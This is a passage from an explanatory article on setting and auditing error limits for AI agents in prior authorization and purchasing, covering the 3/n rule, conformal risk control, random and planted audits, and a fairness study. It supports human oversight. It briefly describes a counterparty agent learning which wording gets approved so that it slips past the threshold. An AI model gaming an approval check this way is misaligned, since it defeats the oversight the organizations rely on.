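After 250 correct drafts, the bound is therefore about 1.2%, and after the roughly 3,000 cases in Lonkar's calculation, it is 0.1%. The number of correct drafts the hospital should require depends on what a mistake costs. In the earlier example of a $12 review and a $480 mistake, the agent may be wrong up to 2.5% of the time, and 120 correct drafts are enough to show that it stays within that limit. If a mistake costs $12,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 correct drafts.

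A hospital that sends 20 requests per working day collects 250 cases in two and a half weeks and 3,000 in about seven months. A company that places 50 server orders a quarter would need 15 months for 250 orders and 15 years for 3,000, by which time it would have replaced the agent many times. The company therefore cannot establish a bound of 0.1% and has to limit the loss from each order instead.

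If the nurses find one error in 250 drafts, the bound rises from 1.2% to about 1.9%, and the hospital needs roughly 400 drafts in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1.2%. It shouldn't just correct the draft and restart the count from zero. An agent that errs 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting 250 cases right in a row, so with enough restarts it will eventually pass. If the hospital changes the agent after a mistake, it can start a new count, but it should record how many counts it has started.

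The rule also assumes that cases are independent and future cases resemble past ones. Eypasch applied it to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the report, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, and those limits apply only to patients and surgeons like those in the reports. Similarly, 250 correct requests for back scans are little evidence that requests for brain scans will be correct.

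### Choosing a threshold from past mistakes

The 3 / n rule checks a threshold that the hospital has already chosen. *Conformal risk control* is a method for choosing one, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. The hospital collects n past cases for which it knows the right answer and records how confident the agent was in each. It then looks for the most permissive threshold that satisfies

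n / (n + 1) × R + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here R is the average loss the agent would have caused in the past cases at that threshold, B is the largest loss possible in one case, and α is the target.

Suppose the hospital has 999 past cases and a target of 1%. It counts a loss of 1 if the agent would have acted alone and been wrong, and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. If the agent would have made k such errors, the left side of the formula is (k + 1) / 1,000. The hospital can therefore accept at most 9 errors. With these invented results, it would choose 95%:

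| Confidence threshold | Cases the agent handles alone | Errors among them | (k + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 120 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 95% | 300 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 500 | 16 | 1.7% |

The extra 1 allows for the next case, which joins the 999 old ones to make 1,000. At a 95% threshold, the agent would act without approval and be wrong in at most 10 of these cases, even if the new case is one of them. If the new case could equally well have been any of the 1,000, an assumption statisticians call *exchangeability*, the chance that it is one of the 10 is at most 1%.

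The method's main advantage is that the agent's stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate. An agent that reports 95% confidence when it is right 85% of the time can still have a valid threshold, because the method uses confidence only to rank cases. If the ranking is poor, the hospital has to set a strict threshold and the agent handles few cases alone.

Small samples also force the agent to escalate everything. With a 1% target and fewer than 99 past cases, even a perfect record doesn't satisfy the formula. The formula requires many more cases if losses are in dollars. If a bad server order can cost up to $20,000 and the buyer wants to lose at most $10 per order on average, it needs at least 1,999 past orders, because with fewer, B / (n + 1) alone exceeds $10.

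A stricter threshold must also never increase the loss in any case. This holds if the hospital counts only the agent's wrong actions, but not if it counts harm from waiting, since a stricter threshold makes more patients wait. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when this condition fails, the method can miss its target by any amount up to the largest possible loss.

#### What the 1% refers to

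The 1% is a share of all cases, including those the agent hands to a nurse. In the table, the agent makes 9 errors in 999 cases, but it handles only 300 cases alone, so 3% of its automatic decisions are wrong. If it handled only 90 alone and got 9 wrong, 10% of those decisions would be wrong, and the threshold would still pass.

*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measure, which it calls "wrong-accept risk", to software that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays. The target was 5% for each finding. Without escalation, the software was wrong about infiltration in 21.9% of cases. Thresholds from conformal risk control reduced unreviewed errors to 3.5% of cases. For hernia, the software's error rate was already 1.1%, so it could meet the target without escalating anything.

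In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) recommend measuring errors as a share of all cases when there is a fixed budget for harm, and as a share of automated cases when only low-risk cases should be automated. An insurer with a yearly allowance for wrong payments could use the first measure, while a patient whose request never reaches a nurse would care about the second. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the second is harder to guarantee because the number of automated cases varies by chance along with the number of errors. Bai and Jin offer a method for controlling each. If two organizations write an error limit into a contract, they should specify which share they mean.

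*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee is also only an average over both the past cases and the new one. A hospital with an unlucky set of past cases can get a threshold that lets through more than 1%. When Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated a tumor-imaging experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data and a target of 10%, the average risk was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%. The 3 / n rule is stricter. From 999 correct cases, it gives a bound of 0.3%, while conformal risk control would allow a target of 0.1%.

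*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that an overall guarantee can hold while a minority group exceeds the error limit, as can happen with a single error rate for all orders. Suppose 900 of the hospital's 999 cases are back scans with no errors, and the other 99 are brain scans with all nine errors. The threshold still passes, although the agent acts alone and is wrong in 9% of the brain scans. The hospital could set a separate threshold for brain scans, but 99 cases are just enough for a 1% target, and only if the agent makes no errors at that threshold.

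### Errors that nobody looks for

Once the agent acts alone, the easiest cases to review are the ones that reach a person anyway, because the agent escalated them or somebody appealed. Reviewing these cases reveals little about the automatic decisions. The agent escalates when it is unsure, so the nurse never sees the mistakes it makes confidently. If the insurer's agent wrongly approves a scan, nobody appeals, because the hospital gets paid and the patient gets the scan.

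Even for refusals, appeals don't reveal the error rate. In 2024, people appealed 11.5% of refusals in Medicare Advantage, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. From those figures alone, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

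A small random sample gives a far more precise answer. The US health department's inspector general (OIG) drew a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The two sets of figures are from different years.

#### Random audits

The insurer can do the same with its agent's approvals. Each month, software outside the model picks a random sample, and a nurse decides each case before seeing the agent's answer. If the agent approves 1,000 requests a month and the nurse audits 5% of them, a month without errors only puts an upper bound of 6% on the error rate. After a year without errors, the bound falls to 0.5%. The insurer can audit expensive procedures more often than cheaper ones if it weights the results to correct for this and audits some requests of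 every type.

Random audits measure errors better than they prevent them, since at a 5% audit rate, 19 out of 20 wrong approvals go through unexamined. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as a baseline, with a rate high enough to keep unexamined errors within a target however bad the AI is. For a 1% target, that means auditing 99% of decisions. The paper compares this baseline with methods that choose cases by the AI's confidence. Those methods can catch errors with fewer audits, but the insurer still needs to randomly audit some cases in which the agent was confident, because only those audits can reveal that its confidence is misplaced.

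#### Planted mistakes

An audit may find no errors because the auditor missed them. To measure how often this happens, the insurer can plant requests with known mistakes among the cases to audit and count how many the nurse notices. If the nurse notices 80%, then 250 audits that find no errors put the upper bound on the true error rate at about 1.5% instead of 1.2%. If the nurse notices only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, the upper bound would be almost 9%.

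Planted cases, such as a request that is one therapy session short of the requirement, can also test the agent. The two organizations should agree on a data field, hidden from the agents, that marks these cases so that invented patients don't take up real scanner slots. Planted cases test only for mistakes that somebody anticipated, while a random audit can also find new ones.

### Anterior's study of its own system

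*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) uses real requests to test whether Anterior's system for automating insurers' prior authorization makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. All three authors work at Anterior. The system uses language models and fixed rules, and it recommends either approval or escalation to a person, never refusal.

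The study covered 7,166 requests under 27 medical guidelines. Licensed nurses decided the same requests from the same documents, and the researchers counted any disagreement with the nurse as an error, whether the system wrongly approved a request or wrongly escalated one. They compared groups by error rate rather than approval rate, because groups may differ in how often they meet the medical criteria. They decided beforehand to treat differences within 5 percentage points as negligible.

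| Groups | Requests | Error rates | 95% confidence interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 6,505 | 5.8% / 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Younger / older than 51 | 6,786 | 5.8% / 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Lower / higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9% / 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Nonwhite / white | 920 | 6.7% / 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |

The differences by sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed within the margin. The researchers inferred socioeconomic status from the type of insurance. The result for race was inconclusive because few files included it. After the researchers adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic, the interval for race extended beyond 5 points in either direction.

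The margin is generous for a system that errs about 6% of the time, since one group could have an error rate of 6% and another almost 11%. The single error rate could also hide differences in the kind of error each group receives. If one group received more wrong approvals and another more needless escalations, their error rates could be equal, but only patients in the second group would wait longer for care.

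The study is still more useful than a vendor's average accuracy figure. It used requests from live operation, kept the model fixed, set its margin beforehand and reported where there was too little evidence. But its results apply only to requests that nurses reviewed. If an insurer lets the system approve requests without a nurse, it needs to audit a random sample of those approvals. Selvaraj and colleagues also call for routine and independent audits.

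### When to retest and when to move the limit

All this evidence comes from one version of each agent, working under one set of rules with one counterparty. Organizations have little experience to draw on when any of these changes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found limited direct evidence on how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

#### A new model or a new policy

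*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists common changes after release: vendor updates to the model, the organization's adjustments to its prompts, and growth in the collection of documents. After any of these, the hospital can replay its stored cases within hours and then run the new version in parallel for a few days. It should never use some of the cases for adjusting prompts, or the agent will gradually fit the test.

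A new model at the insurer is an equally good reason to retest, because the insurer's agent may read the hospital's drafts differently. The contract could require two weeks' notice of a model change, except for urgent security fixes. After an urgent fix, people would review every automatic action until the new version passed the test.

If the insurer starts to require eight weeks of physical therapy instead of six, some past decisions will no longer be the right answers, and someone has to correct them before the hospital can replay the cases. Kwong and colleagues suggest also asking whether the patients, the way staff record data, or standard medical practice have changed.

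#### Rising errors and reversals

The hospital or the insurer should decide in advance how many errors will lower the limit. Suppose the insurer accepts an error rate of 1%, a nurse audits 100 automatic approvals a month, and the insurer lowers the limit after any month with four or more errors. If the true rate is 1%, the insurer will lower the limit unnecessarily in about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 5%, the insurer will lower the limit after the first month about three times out of four.

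Reversals on appeal are a weaker signal, because their number also depends on how many people appeal. KFF reports that people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, so reversals could have increased even if insurers made no more mistakes. A rise in reversals should therefore lead to a larger random audit before anyone concludes that the agent has become worse.

Several incidents close together may need a faster response than the same number spread over a year. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a project in which one AI incident can trigger others. Full delegation is cheaper to run, but human involvement helps contain the damage, so the better choice changes as incidents accumulate. The paper leaves open whether incidents grow or die out when several agents are connected. In the server order example, one misread price list could cause a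 series of bad orders, so the buyer might suspend automatic orders from that seller after the second.

#### A counterparty that adapts

A threshold can also stop working because the other organization's agent adapts to it. If the hospital's agent learns which wording the insurer's agent approves, its new requests no longer resemble those the insurer used to calculate the threshold, so neither the 3 / n rule nor conformal risk control applies.

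The insurer can watch for signs of this, such as an approval rate that rises although the patients haven't changed, or a growing share of requests that use the same sentence. A buyer with a $500 cap should look for a growing number of $499 orders. Random audits still work against a counterparty that adapts, because it can't tell which cases the nurse will check against the original records.

#### Lowering quickly and raising slowly

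Evidence against a limit arrives faster than evidence for it. Four errors in a month can justify lowering a limit, but at 100 audits a month, it takes three months without an error to bound the error rate at 1% again. The contract should therefore let either organization lower a limit immediately, but require both to agree before raising it. It can also state the conditions for changing a limit in advance, as the EU's fraud-linked payment limits do.

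Raising a limit lets the agent handle cases that it has never handled alone. If the buyer raises its agent's cap from $500 to $1,000, the agent's record on smaller orders is weak evidence about how it will handle an $800 order, which may involve different goods. The buyer can keep requiring human approval for every order between $500 and $1,000 until the agent has gotten enough of them right.

Lowering a limit sends more cases to people, so if the insurer's nurses already have a full queue, patients will wait longer just when the agent is least reliable. The insurer can reduce the extra work by lowering the limit only for the type of scan in which the errors occurred. It should also arrange in advance who will take over those cases.
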